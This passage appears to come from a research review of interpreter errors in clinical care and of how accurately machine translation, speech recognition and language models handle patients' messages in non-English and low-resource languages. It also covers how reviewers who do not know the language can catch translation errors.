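The coding schemes used in California and Tehran record what the interpreter got wrong but not whether the clinician realised it. The closest evidence comes from a short survey that Nápoles and colleagues gave after each visit. Clinicians' ratings of the interpreting did not differ by type of interpreter, even though ad hoc interpreters were wrong about twice as often as professionals. Patients liked professionals on video best but gave ad hoc interpreters and in-person professionals the same average rating. The doctors who later read the transcripts, however, judged ad hoc interpreters worse than professionals on video at conveying what the clinician meant.

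The survey included only five visits with ad hoc interpreters, so it could have missed a moderate difference in the clinicians' ratings. Still, an error rate of 54% should be hard to overlook. The researchers suggest that busy clinicians may be content to have any interpreter at all.

Clinicians' confidence in their own skill is not much of a safeguard either. *Health care professional’s communication through an interpreter where language barriers exist* surveyed Swedish neonatal units and found that staff in every profession rated their ability to communicate through an interpreter as strong, but it notes that such self-assessments tend to be too generous.

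Clinicians do notice some omissions. Hagan, Hunt and colleagues interviewed seven psychiatrists for *Ad hoc interpreters in South African psychiatric services* (2020). One described patients speaking three hundred words and the interpreter turning round to say, "Yes, he says it's true". Another said that in a language you do not understand at all, "you're not even going to realise that it gets lost". A psychologist in Qatar, quoted in *Patient and clinician experiences of language barriers*, had found "many times" that poor interpreting had left out details about suicide risk.

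Clinicians get no warning of an interpreting error when the answer they hear is about the length they expect and fits their question. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* describes a dementia assessment in which a Swedish clinician asked whether the patient had lost interest in how they looked. The interpreter made this a statement, telling the patient in Arabic that they no longer cared about their looks. The patient said no. That was also a plausible answer to the clinician's original question, so the clinician had no reason to doubt it.

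Clinicians may also be wrong about the kind of error they are missing. In the interviews by Hagan and colleagues, psychiatrists worried that interpreters tidied up confused speech and so hid signs of illness. In the recordings by Kilian and colleagues, errors tended instead to make patients seem sicker. Both probably happen, and the samples are small. But a psychiatrist who tried to allow for the errors she expected might have made some diagnoses less accurate.

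### Training, briefing and repeating back

Training has the clearest association with fewer dangerous errors. In the 2012 study by Flores and colleagues, 2% of the errors made by professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training had potential consequences, compared with 12% of the errors made by those with less training. Years of experience made no significant difference. One plausible reason is that interpreters do not learn from mistakes that go uncorrected, and in most consultations nobody else in the room is able to point them out.

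A hundred hours of training takes about two and a half weeks full time, so the result is attractive to a hospital that now relies on its guards to interpret. But the study did not assign interpreters to training at random, and those with more training may have been better to begin with. The term "professional" also covers a wide range of training. The Californian interpreters had taken a 40-hour course and passed an exam, but still got about a quarter of the segments wrong.

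Briefing the interpreter before the visit is cheaper, but there is little evidence that it helps. The relatives in Tehran were told to translate everything without adding or omitting anything, and they still added a good deal. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether they would have done worse without the instructions. Keeping each turn short may help more, since an interpreter will forget some of a long speech. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023), in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, cite two studies in which remote interpreters who spoke almost simultaneously made fewer errors than those who waited for the speaker to finish.

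Clinicians can check part of the conversation themselves by asking the patient to repeat the instructions in her own words, which is called teach-back. In the systematic review *Teach-back*, 95% of studies found the technique effective, though most tested patients' learning immediately afterwards. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* describes a hospital project in which doctors used teach-back at discharge and corrected misunderstandings on the spot, but did not record how many.

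Teach-back, in which the patient repeats the instruction in her own words, could have caught the Tylenol error even though her answer would also have passed through the interpreter. If she had said "every four hours" and the interpreter had translated that faithfully, the doctor would have heard the wrong number. Teach-back fails if the interpreter quietly corrects the patient or answers for her. Ad hoc interpreters in California answered for someone in 16% of segments, compared with 1% for professionals.

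Teach-back also checks only what the patient has been told. To check what the patient has said, the clinician has to repeat it and ask whether it is right. Asking "So your chest hurts when you walk fast?" would have given the man with breathing trouble a chance to say no. A chatbot could do the same for the pregnant woman with the headache, asking her in her own language, "You can see clearly, is that right?" She could then catch the error even if every English reader in the programme had missed it. But the check would fail if the same software misread her reply.

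### How far the comparison with software holds

A good interpreter can tell when she has not understood. One of the California interpreters, while passing on instructions for a cough syrup, stopped to ask whether the patient should take two teaspoons twice a day or four times a day. Designers can make software ask such questions too, but the software has to detect that something is unclear.

Hospitals can retrain or dismiss professional interpreters, so the point people often make, that interpreters are accountable, holds for professionals. It hardly applies to a patient's daughter. Most of the guards in the Western Cape work for an outside security company and interpret as a favour, and it is hard to see who would hold them responsible for a mistranslated symptom. A software company with a contract may be easier to hold to account than a relative or a guard.

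A doctor working through an interpreter can see the patient wince, examine her and order a test. If the interpreter invents chest pain, the likely result is an unnecessary electrocardiogram. Nobody examines a woman texting a chatbot from home, so errors at the same rate could do her more harm.

A language model's error can also affect far more patients than an interpreter's. If a system misinterpreted one local expression for blurred vision, and the expression appeared in one message in a thousand, a service receiving 15,000 questions a day, as PROMPTS does, would misunderstand 15 women every day in the same way. An interpreter who didn't know the expression would mislead only her own patients, and a colleague might well know it. However, developers who find the fault can correct it for everyone at once, whereas a hospital has to train its interpreters one by one. The developers would have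 to test the expression again with each new model.

A language model's errors should also be easier to find. Interpreters' speech leaves no record unless someone makes one, so researchers had to record, transcribe and translate 13 psychiatric evaluations to count those 57 errors. A text chatbot produces a transcript as it works, and a voice service can also keep the audio, though someone who knows the language still has to check a sample.

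### A fair test against ad hoc interpreters

To find out whether a model does better than the people it would replace, researchers would have to test both in the same clinic. They could randomly assign visits to the software or to the usual interpreter, whether a guard, a nurse or a relative. Staff at the Californian clinic considered it unethical to assign patients to ad hoc interpreters, because professionals were available. That objection is weaker where patients now get only ad hoc interpreting. There, the main ethical concern is using the software, which would need to do well on recorded conversations before anyone tried it on patients.

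Bilingual coders would then work from uniformly formatted transcripts, so that they could not tell a person from a program. The main result should be the number of critical errors per visit, since the share of errors that are critical can mislead. To find out which errors went unnoticed, the researchers could ask the clinician after each visit to write down the patient's complaint and the plan. Someone who speaks the patient's language could ask the patient the same questions. Any critical error in the recording that nobody had corrected by then would count as missed.

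Such a trial would have to be much larger than the studies so far. If half of the visits with ad hoc interpreters contained a critical error and the software cut that to 35%, researchers would need about 170 visits in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if a few guards did most of the interpreting. The result would hold only for that language and that version of the model.

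The trial should also include a third group of visits, interpreted in person or by video by people with 100 hours of training. Otherwise a hospital could learn that software interprets better than an untrained guard, but not whether training the guard would have been the better choice.

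## How much accuracy is lost outside English

An overseer who reads only English can test the system thoroughly in English, but good results there are much weaker evidence about how it will perform in Hausa than bad results are. A model that gives dangerous advice about headaches in English will probably give it in Hausa too, but good advice in English may not carry over. How much accuracy is lost depends on the language and the model, and on whether the system has to translate, transcribe speech or answer in the patient's language.

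### Translation

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate on 100 sets of instructions that emergency doctors had typed for patients going home. Bilingual translators put the results back into English, and clinicians judged them. Of the 647 sentences, 92% were accurate in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. The clinicians thought that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could do significant harm. For example, one doctor told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it, until the patient had talked to the kidney doctor, but the Chinese translation meant that the patient should keep taking it.

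Some of the translation errors came from mistakes in the doctors' English. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and Google Translate translated "stain" literally. Spelling and grammar mistakes roughly tripled the odds of a harmful error in the Chinese translations.

Those figures are now out of date. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 and found that both translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. The review *Beyond translation* reports that accuracy in Russian was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of the full instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. Russian has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of text cannot be the only reason that some languages are translated less accurately. ChatGPT-4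 is several generations old, and Briva-Iglesias cites a study in which a later model, GPT-4o, translated instructions for children's care into Spanish about as well as professionals did.

Results are very different for low-resource languages. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used 34 real sets of instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators scored a machine translation and a human translation of each section without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of translated sections with at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

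| Language | Sections, software | Sections, professional | Whole sets, software | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In one section a feeding tube became a "test tube". In another, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".

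Even the professionals' Chinese translations failed in most of the sets on this strict scale, so the gap between the software and the professionals is more informative than the absolute numbers. The software was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which is not a large language model, so the Somali result does not show how badly a current language model would do in Somali. The hospital had briefly tried a language model but rejected it, partly for fear that it would invent content. Still, a hospital that had tested the Azure tool only in Spanish would have seen nothing wrong with it. A study of six languages in Briva-Iglesias's review, including Armenian, Bengali and Somali, also found that translations were weaker for languages with little digital text. All five of these studies included Spanish, and none included Hausa, Swahili or Hindi.

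The section and whole-set columns differ mostly because a whole set contains more sentences, each of which could contain an error. The instructions that Khoong and colleagues used averaged six or seven sentences. If each Chinese sentence had an 8% chance of a harmful error, and the errors were independent, about 40% of patients would have received at least one. For Spanish, with a 2% chance per sentence, about one patient in eight would have. Errors tend to cluster in badly typed instructions, so the real shares were probably lower. Even so, a vendor can truthfully report that 92% of sentences contain no harmful error while a large minority of patients receive one. Overseers should ask for the share of whole messages, or whole conversations, that contain a harmful error.

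Accuracy also depends on the direction of translation. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models had particular difficulty translating from English or French into African languages. They were better at understanding African languages. Gemini 2.0, for example, sorted texts by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. In a system that translates patients' messages into English and replies back into their language, the weaker step is therefore likely to be translating the reply, which happens after the English version that the overseer reads in the log.

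### Speech recognition

Tests with American voices may be a poor guide to how well a speech recognition system transcribes a Nigerian nurse speaking English. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested systems on medical English in African accents, and most had average word error rates above 40%. The best, which a company had tuned for African speech, averaged 15%.

Recordings of real consultations are rare. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) compares eight speech recognisers on 162 of them, collected on mobile phones in the busy wards and clinics of an Indian psychiatric hospital. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a word error rate of 14% in Indian English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada, a major language of southern India. Whisper-large-v3, which many developers use because it is free, had error rates of 47%, 72% and 99% respectively. In a typical Kannada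 recording, Google's dedicated speech service left out 84% of the words.

The averages also hide differences between speakers. Kumar and colleagues examined these using a recogniser from the Indian company Sarvam. Its median error rate was 57% for patients and 50% for doctors, and it did worse with patients who had not finished university. Patients give short, broken answers and use more local vocabulary, and they may sit further from the phone. A developer who tests a system on colleagues reading from a script will miss most of these problems.

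The broadest recent figures for African languages come from *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), which tested speech recognisers on unscripted speech in 20 languages. On recordings about health, Sahara-v2 had an average word error rate of 16%, compared with 30% for Gemini 3 Flash. Sahara-v2's rate was 12% in Swahili, 14% in Kinyarwanda, 18% in Hausa and 35% in Fulani. All three researchers work for the company that makes Sahara-v2. They used Gemini to label the recordings by subject, and when people checked a sample, fewer than half of the labels were right, so the health figures are rough.

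Sahara-v2's rate for health recordings in Twi was only 10%. Moore and colleagues tested other recognisers on young Ghanaians' health vocabulary and found none that did better than 56% in Twi. The systems and recordings differed, and Awobade and colleagues had few Twi recordings, so both numbers could be right. But an overseer would learn little from either one about a third group of speakers.

A low word error rate also does not show that the meaning survived, because the measure gives no extra weight to a negation or a drug name. If "cannot" becomes "can" in the headache message, one word in 16 is wrong, an error rate of about 6%. Even the best system had a higher average error rate than that in each of the 14 languages that Awobade and colleagues compared in most detail. In Swahili the negation is part of the verb ("naona" means "I see" and "sioni" means "I do not see"), so losing it also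 counts as only one wrong word.

Awobade and colleagues report separate rates for sentences that contain numbers (20%) and names (23%). These rates are averages over every word in those sentences, so they do not show how often the number itself was wrong.

Word error rate can also make a system look worse than it is. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, report a Yoruba test with 79% of words wrong but only 31% of characters. Many of the words were nearly right, and a reader or a good language model might recover them. But the recognisers had the most trouble with tone, and the Yoruba words for "husband" and "vehicle" differ only in tone. A more useful test for a health service would list the words that change what a patient should do, such as negations, danger signs, drug names, doses and durations, and count how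 many the system gets right.

### The model's own answers

*Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* is the broadest test of how much accuracy is lost outside English when the patient's words reach the model intact. It covers English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian, and four clinical tasks: answering health questions, writing radiology reports, diagnosing glaucoma, and predicting which intensive care patients will need a breathing tube again.

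The models did worse in the less-resourced languages on every task, but the size of the drop varied widely. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders score against doctors' criteria, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.32, or by about 15%. Accuracy on glaucoma fell from 51% to 33%. In the intensive care task, the share of the patient's measurements that the models picked out of the record fell from 100% to 48.5%. An overseer who knew only the HealthBench result would conclude that language mattered little. Not every model showed this pattern. One large model, Qwen3 VL 235B, lost less, and its glaucoma results showed no consistent order among the languages.

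The researchers also compared three ways of prompting: having the model work in the patient's language, having it reason in English, and translating the question into English and the answer back. Translation consistently restored performance, and it would also give English-speaking overseers a text they can read. But the Indian maternal-health assistant in *MATRI* did worse when software translated the questions first. Both results are plausible, because translation should help where the translator handles the language better than the model does, and hurt where it loses a local expression that the model would have interpreted correctly. A developer has to try both designs in each language.

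The study then had physicians correct 150 records drawn from 50 dialogues, and they edited nearly all of them. Records made through Thai needed the most correction, with a modification score of 59%, compared with about 51% for records made through English or directly in Chinese. So most of the correction had nothing to do with crossing a language barrier. The models' confidence was little help in finding the errors, ranging from slightly worse than chance to moderately better.

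*Safety That Does Not Transfer* gives the clearest contrast for an African language between small models and the best ones. It used 12 matched questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and raters scored each answer from 2 (correct) to -1 (harmful). Five small models that a clinic could run on its own machines averaged 1.57 in English and -0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model from Google scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Two of the small models had extra medical training, but it did not help their Hausa answers. One of them, MedGemma, produced no answer to most of the Hausa questions.

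The two raters disagreed about how many of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. One counted garbled replies to an emergency as harmful, because the patient would not learn that she had to go to hospital, and the other usually did not. The share of harmful answers was 25% or 38%, depending on the definition, compared with 5% in English. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, but both raters found a large difference between the small models and the frontier model.

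Other studies have found much smaller losses. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025) compared ten languages on 4,917 cases and found little difference. In Rwanda, the models that Rutunda and colleagues tested lost only 0.15 points out of five in Kinyarwanda. However, the rare-disease cases were vignettes that the researchers generated from structured data, with every symptom already given its proper medical name, unlike in a patient's voice message. The choice of language can also matter between two well-resourced languages. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues had two physicians score five models on 180 cases in English and French, and found that the language affected both reasoning and diagnosis.

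### The wrong country as well as the wrong language

A comparison with a standard English test usually varies the country as well as the language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking eight models 100 questions about health and population statistics, such as the national fertility rate, in English and four Nigerian languages. It asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States.

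The country a question was about affected accuracy more than the language it was asked in. In English, the models averaged about 50% on the British and American questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered accuracy by another 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on the British and American ones, where there was more accuracy to lose. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English barely helped, which suggests that the errors were not simply due to difficulty expressing the answers in Yoruba.

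An English-speaking overseer can do something about this part of the problem alone, by asking the model about local conditions in English. The problem may be smaller for treatment than for statistics. In the Hausa study, raters scored answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, and the models did well in English. Patients rarely ask for statistics such as the national fertility rate. Also, 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers on the statistics test came from a single survey report, so a model that didn't know that report would get most of them wrong.

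### What government institutes found

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old. Speakers of each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. The share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English figure. In one category, privacy, English did worse than other languages, so English is not always the safest.

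These figures should not reassure anyone responsible for a health service. The prompts dealt with matters such as crime, privacy and attempts to trick the model, and a model could often pass by refusing, whereas a woman with a severe headache needs an answer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* also objects that tests of refusal cannot tell correct medical advice from confident nonsense. The institutes did observe failures that would matter to such a patient, including meaningless or off-topic text, which was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) adds that the languages looked fairly similar under automated grading until human reviewers found discrepancies, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

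### Why models do worse

Language models learn from text, and most languages have little of it online. In the Nigerian test, average accuracy was highest in English, followed by Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, broadly in line with how much web text each language has. Of the 14 African languages compared in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Swahili was the best resourced and had the best scores. Nigerian Pidgin is an exception. It has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, but the models scored less than 3 points lower in it than in English, presumably because so much of Pidgin comes from English.

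Such correlations do not prove that more text would help, but developers who have added text offer better evidence. Anthropic reports that its models improved after it gathered better training data in ten Indian languages, though it gives no figures and acknowledges that AI models still do better in English.

Another cause is the way software splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, before a model processes it. Developers choose the fragments by how often they occur in the training text, so a common English word is usually one token, while an Amharic word may take several. The model then has to assemble the meaning from fragments it has rarely seen, and the same message takes more computation to process. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) attributes a barely intelligible Amharic answer from the model Qwen 2.5 to this splitting.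 When the researchers reworded the question more naturally, the model answered in Chinese characters. This single example cannot separate the effect of tokens from that of scarce training text, because the same languages have both problems.

Patients and models also mix languages. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script, but this doesn't help when patients type Hindi in Latin letters. In the institutes' test, the models' answers mixed languages in every language tested except English and French. One small model in the Hausa study answered a substantial minority of questions in Swahili, an unrelated language that few people in northern Nigeria could read.

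Finally, some words for symptoms and remedies have no English equivalent. The Hausa test included a question about "agbo", a traditional remedy, and the word seemed to confuse the models. However, "agbo" is a Yoruba word, so the test itself contained a mistake. Tests translated from English rarely contain such local words, so they tend to understate the loss of accuracy. Translation errors can also make a model look worse than it is. The medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026) measures how much these errors change the scores.

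### Whether the gap is closing

The accuracy gap between English and other languages is closing fast for the best models on written text. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists each model's scores on a broad set of exam questions as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. In an earlier version, the best Yoruba score was 78.9%, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since changed the test set, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the difference is too large for the new test set alone to explain.

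Cheaper models have improved even more but still lag. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 46.1% in Yoruba, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.0%. A programme answering thousands of messages a day may well choose a cheap model. Anthropic obtained the newer scores at maximum effort, a setting the programme may not use.

Exams with set answers are an easier test than the Nigerian study, in which models had to produce the facts themselves. There, GPT-5.6 got 28 questions right in English and 22 in Yoruba, and Claude Opus 5 got 28 and 24. With 100 questions, these differences could partly be chance. Weaker models' scores fell much further, with Mistral Large 3 dropping from 17 to 2.

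A gap can also reopen, as it did after the further training in *HerHealthEval*. Once the researchers had measured the collapse in French and Arabic, they could correct it. The share of missed cases fell to 57% in French and 56% in Arabic, slightly below English but still far too high. The English scores had hardly moved, so no one could have told from them that a correction was needed.

Overseers can reasonably expect a current frontier model to understand a clearly typed question in Swahili or Hindi nearly as well as in English. They have no comparable reason to trust a small model in Hausa or any voice service in Fulani.

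### What would settle it for one language

Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* reports a proposal to base the amount of testing on how well a language pair has already been studied. For a well-studied pair such as English and Spanish, hospitals would skip the initial study and monitor the translations in use. For languages with little digital text, an independent body would have to show in a prospective study that the tool was safe before any clinic used it.

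For a chatbot, such a study should begin with messages from people who speak the language, as they would really send them, including voice recordings from cheap phones and the usual mixture of languages. Professional translators would then translate each one into English. The researchers would run both versions of each message through the complete system and have bilingual clinicians check what the patient finally receives for critical errors.

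Overseers could find the cause of a failure by rerunning the message, first with a correct transcript in place of the software's and then with the professional English translation. If the correct transcript fixes the problem, the speech recognition was at fault. If only the English translation fixes it, the system cannot handle the patient's language well enough. If the answer is still wrong in English, the system is getting the medicine wrong, and an English test would have found the problem.

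The number of messages in a test matters more than the number of topics. If a system handles 100 emergency messages without missing one, its true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as 3%. With 300 messages and no misses, the upper limit falls to 1%. Few of the tests described here had close to that many emergencies in one low-resource language.

English testing becomes more useful after a system has passed a test on the patients' own messages. A programme that updates its guidance on iron tablets can then check most of the medical content in English and have a bilingual reviewer read the new replies. If it changes the model, the speech recogniser or the translation software, it needs to repeat the test on the patients' messages.

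## Whether reviewers can catch dangerous errors without knowing the language

A programme whose system has passed such a test still has to check messages regularly, usually with staff who read only English. Without help, these staff are close to guessing. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) reports that people who knew no Spanish noticed no errors in machine translations between Spanish and English, not even clumsy wording that English speakers had picked out while the researchers were preparing the material. Aids such as back-translation help, but how much depends on the aid, the language, and whether the reviewer has an English original to compare with.

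### How the aids work

Suppose a doctor writes, "Hold your water tablets until Monday." She means the patient should stop taking these diuretics and start again on Monday. Software translates the sentence into the patient's language, and the doctor has to decide whether to give the patient the translation.

In back-translation, the same program often translates the doctor's sentence and then translates the result back into English, since anyone using Google Translate can reverse the direction with a click. Only the doctor judges the back-translation, by comparing it with her original sentence.

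Quality estimation software scores an English text and its translation as a pair. Developers train it to predict human ratings of translations. COMET-QE, which Mehandru and colleagues used in their experiment with physicians, produces a score between -1 and 1. Few doctors would know what to do with a score of 0.09, so the researchers replaced the numbers with three labels. Translations scoring above 0.101 were labelled as consistent in meaning with the original, those between 0.072 and 0.101 as keeping most of the meaning, and those below 0.072 as keeping only some of it and missing significant parts. The researchers chose these cut-offs using one bilingual physician's ratings of 125 other sentences. The middle band is so narrow that a slight change in the score could move a translation from the worst label to the best.

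*AskQE* adds several steps to back-translation. A language model first breaks the English text into separate facts, and a second program discards any that the text does not support. A language model then writes questions about the remaining facts, three or four for a typical passage. It answers them once from the original English and once from the back-translation, and the doctor looks for answers that differ. The software can also average the similarity of the paired answers into a single score. Its developers simulated decisions to accept or reject medical translations. Decisions based on this score matched those based on professional translators' error markings 76% of the time, compared with 69% for a score of the similarity between the original and the back-translation, and 64% for a newer relative of COMET-QE.

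The question method has trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". This is a problem in medicine, where a headache and a severe headache can call for different advice.

### When the return step misleads

Suppose a doctor writes, "Hold your water tablets until Monday," and the software translates "hold" with a word that means "keep up" but can also mean "hold". When the software translates the sentence back, it chooses "hold", so the result matches the doctor's sentence exactly and she approves it. The patient reads, "Keep up your water tablets until Monday," and goes on taking them. In the 2019 test by Khoong and colleagues, Google Translate mistranslated "hold" in this way when translating "hold the kidney medicine" into Chinese.

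The return step can also make a good translation look wrong. This time the patient's version correctly tells her to stop taking the tablets until Monday, but the program mistranslates the term for water tablets and returns, "Do not take your tablets with water until Monday." The alarmed doctor withholds the correct sentence. The patient goes home without a written instruction, or a bilingual reviewer spends ten minutes finding that there was no problem.

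Question tables would not catch the error in the first case, because the software would answer "hold them" from both texts when asked what the patient should do with the water tablets until Monday. *AskQE* argues that such cases should be rare because a good translation system is unlikely to hide an error when translating back. At worst, it would add new errors, making the tool overcautious. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, reviews research that is less reassuring. Early work used the idiom "tit for tat" to show that a bad translation can produce a perfect back-translation. Later studies found that back-translation scores agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. A programme could therefore use back-translation to choose between two systems, but a perfect match on one sentence is weak evidence that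 the sentence was translated correctly.

The doctor can make the first kind of failure less likely by writing English with only one possible meaning. For example, "Stop taking your water tablets. Start again on Monday" avoids the word "hold", which the software could misread.

### Physicians who knew no Chinese

Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation and quality estimation on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The researchers took 28 sentences from six real sets of emergency department instructions, choosing complicated sentences and words with several meanings, and ran them through Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians independently judged whether each translation conveyed the English and how much harm it could do, then met to settle their disagreements about harm. They labeled 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and judged that nine could have caused moderate harm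 or worse.

Each participant first judged the sentences without any aid, deciding whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same sentences with either back-translations (35 participants) or the quality labels (30 participants), assigned at random. The researchers told all participants to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to disregard the risk of a lawsuit.

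The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards people for being sure when they are right and penalises them for being sure when they are wrong:

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (± c/5)

S is the number of sentences, and c is the physician's confidence in each decision, positive if the decision is correct and negative if it is wrong. Suppose a physician judges three sentences, two correctly with confidence 5 and 3, and one wrongly with confidence 4. Her score is (1 + 0.6 - 0.8)/3, or about 0.27. If she had rated her confidence in the wrong decision as 1, she would have scored 0.47. The published scores are multiplied by 100, which would make these 27 and 47.

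The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. Even 19.6 is poor, since a physician who was always fully confident would reach it by judging 60% of the sentences correctly.

The order was reversed for the dangerous sentences. The table shows the share of physicians who decided correctly on the six harmful translations for which the paper reports results.

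| Instruction | Possible harm | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics, with doses and times | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response probably made you faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
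| Do not drink or drive while taking Norco, an opioid painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

Part of the reason is that the software wrongly labelled two of the nine harmful translations as consistent with the original. But the wording of the labels probably mattered more. Five others, including both rated highly harmful, were labelled as keeping most of the meaning. A doctor who reads that cannot tell whether the missing part is a polite phrase or the dose. The life-threatening translation had the worst label, and 80% of the physicians who saw that label withheld the translation. Back-translation let physicians see what had gone wrong and apply their medical knowledge.

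However, back-translation's advantage may partly reflect greater caution among the physicians who used it. They did better on bad translations but worse on good ones than physicians who had the labels. A reviewer who rejects every translation catches every error, so these percentages overstate how well back-translation helped people tell good translations from bad.

Physicians did not much like either aid, but they had more confidence in the quality labels, which they rated 2.6 out of 5 for clinical use, than in Google Translate with back-translation, which they rated 1.6. A hospital that let its doctors choose would probably end up with the quality labels, which missed more of the dangerous errors.

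### Four aids for English speakers without Spanish

Ki and colleagues ran a larger comparison with members of the public. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States, excluded one who failed the attention checks, and showed each of the others 20 Spanish translations of official COVID-19 information. Five bilingual annotators had labelled ten of the translations as safe to share and ten as needing bilingual review. A language model had created the errors by altering correct translations, for instance by leaving out a phrase or changing its meaning.

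Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids. Two aids flagged errors directly, either with software that highlighted suspect words in the Spanish or with a short assessment in English written by a language model. The other two, back-translation and a question table made with AskQE, required participants to make the comparison themselves.

| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Unsafe translations caught | Safe translations approved | Right decisions changed to wrong |
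|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59% | 65% | 55% | 75% | 10% |
| Written assessment | 63% | 69% | 68% | 71% | 13% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 62% | 81% | 7% |
| Question table | 66% | 77% | 69% | 85% | 8% |

Without an aid, participants caught 51% of the unsafe translations, no better than chance. Participants who used the question table did best, but they were already the most accurate before they saw it. Back-translation and the question table helped about equally, each by around 11 percentage points over the group's starting point.

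The last column measures over-reliance, defined here as abandoning a right answer because of the aid. The written assessment caused the most over-reliance, yet people rated it just as helpful as back-translation and the question table. One of them explained, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Highlighting failed because the marked words were in Spanish, and two participants found the highlights largely unhelpful for that reason.

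These participants caught 62% of unsafe translations with back-translation, while the physicians caught an average of 87% of the six harmful ones in the table above. Medical training may account for some of that difference, but the errors were also easier to see in the physicians' experiment. The life-threatening translation gave the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure", and garbled text usually stays garbled when it is translated back. The COVID-19 translations read smoothly but had the wrong content, and in a pilot study that *INVAR-Agri* cites, people trusted fluent wrong translations more than clumsy ones. Current language models seldom write clumsily in languages they know well, so 62% is probably the better guide to what a reviewer would catch today.

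### From the experiment to a day's messages

About half of the translations in both experiments were bad. Far fewer are bad in ordinary use, so a larger share of warnings would be false alarms. Suppose 80 of 1,000 translated sentences could do significant harm, the rate in the 2019 test of Google Translate in Chinese. If reviewers performed as Ki and colleagues' participants did with back-translation, they would stop about 50 of the 80 and miss the other 30. They would also stop around 180 sentences that were fine. A bilingual reviewer would then receive about 230 sentences, most of them sound, and the share of harmful sentences among those sent to patients would fall from 8% to 4%.

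Sending a bilingual reviewer less than a quarter of the text saves considerable work and cuts the number of harmful sentences from 80 to about 30. That is still far from safe, and the true figures are likely to be worse. Participants saw a bad translation every other time, so they had much more reason to stay alert than a doctor whose last thirty back-translations all looked fine. Back-translation can also give people false confidence. *INVAR-Agri* describes a study of 52 users in which it made them more confident in their translations without making the translations better.

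### Languages with little digital text

Spanish and Chinese are among the languages that translation software handles best. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with reviewers for Hausa, Kinyarwanda or any other low-resource language, so the evidence for those languages comes from tests of the software alone.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* reports the most encouraging result. Four models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, translated 22 patient documents into eight languages and back into English, and software scored how closely the result matched the original in meaning. Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored about 0.95 out of 1, the same as Spanish. The models left 68% of the English medical terms untranslated in Tagalog, which could have raised the scores, but translations that kept more English did not score significantly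 higher. Using a different model to translate back into English also made almost no difference.

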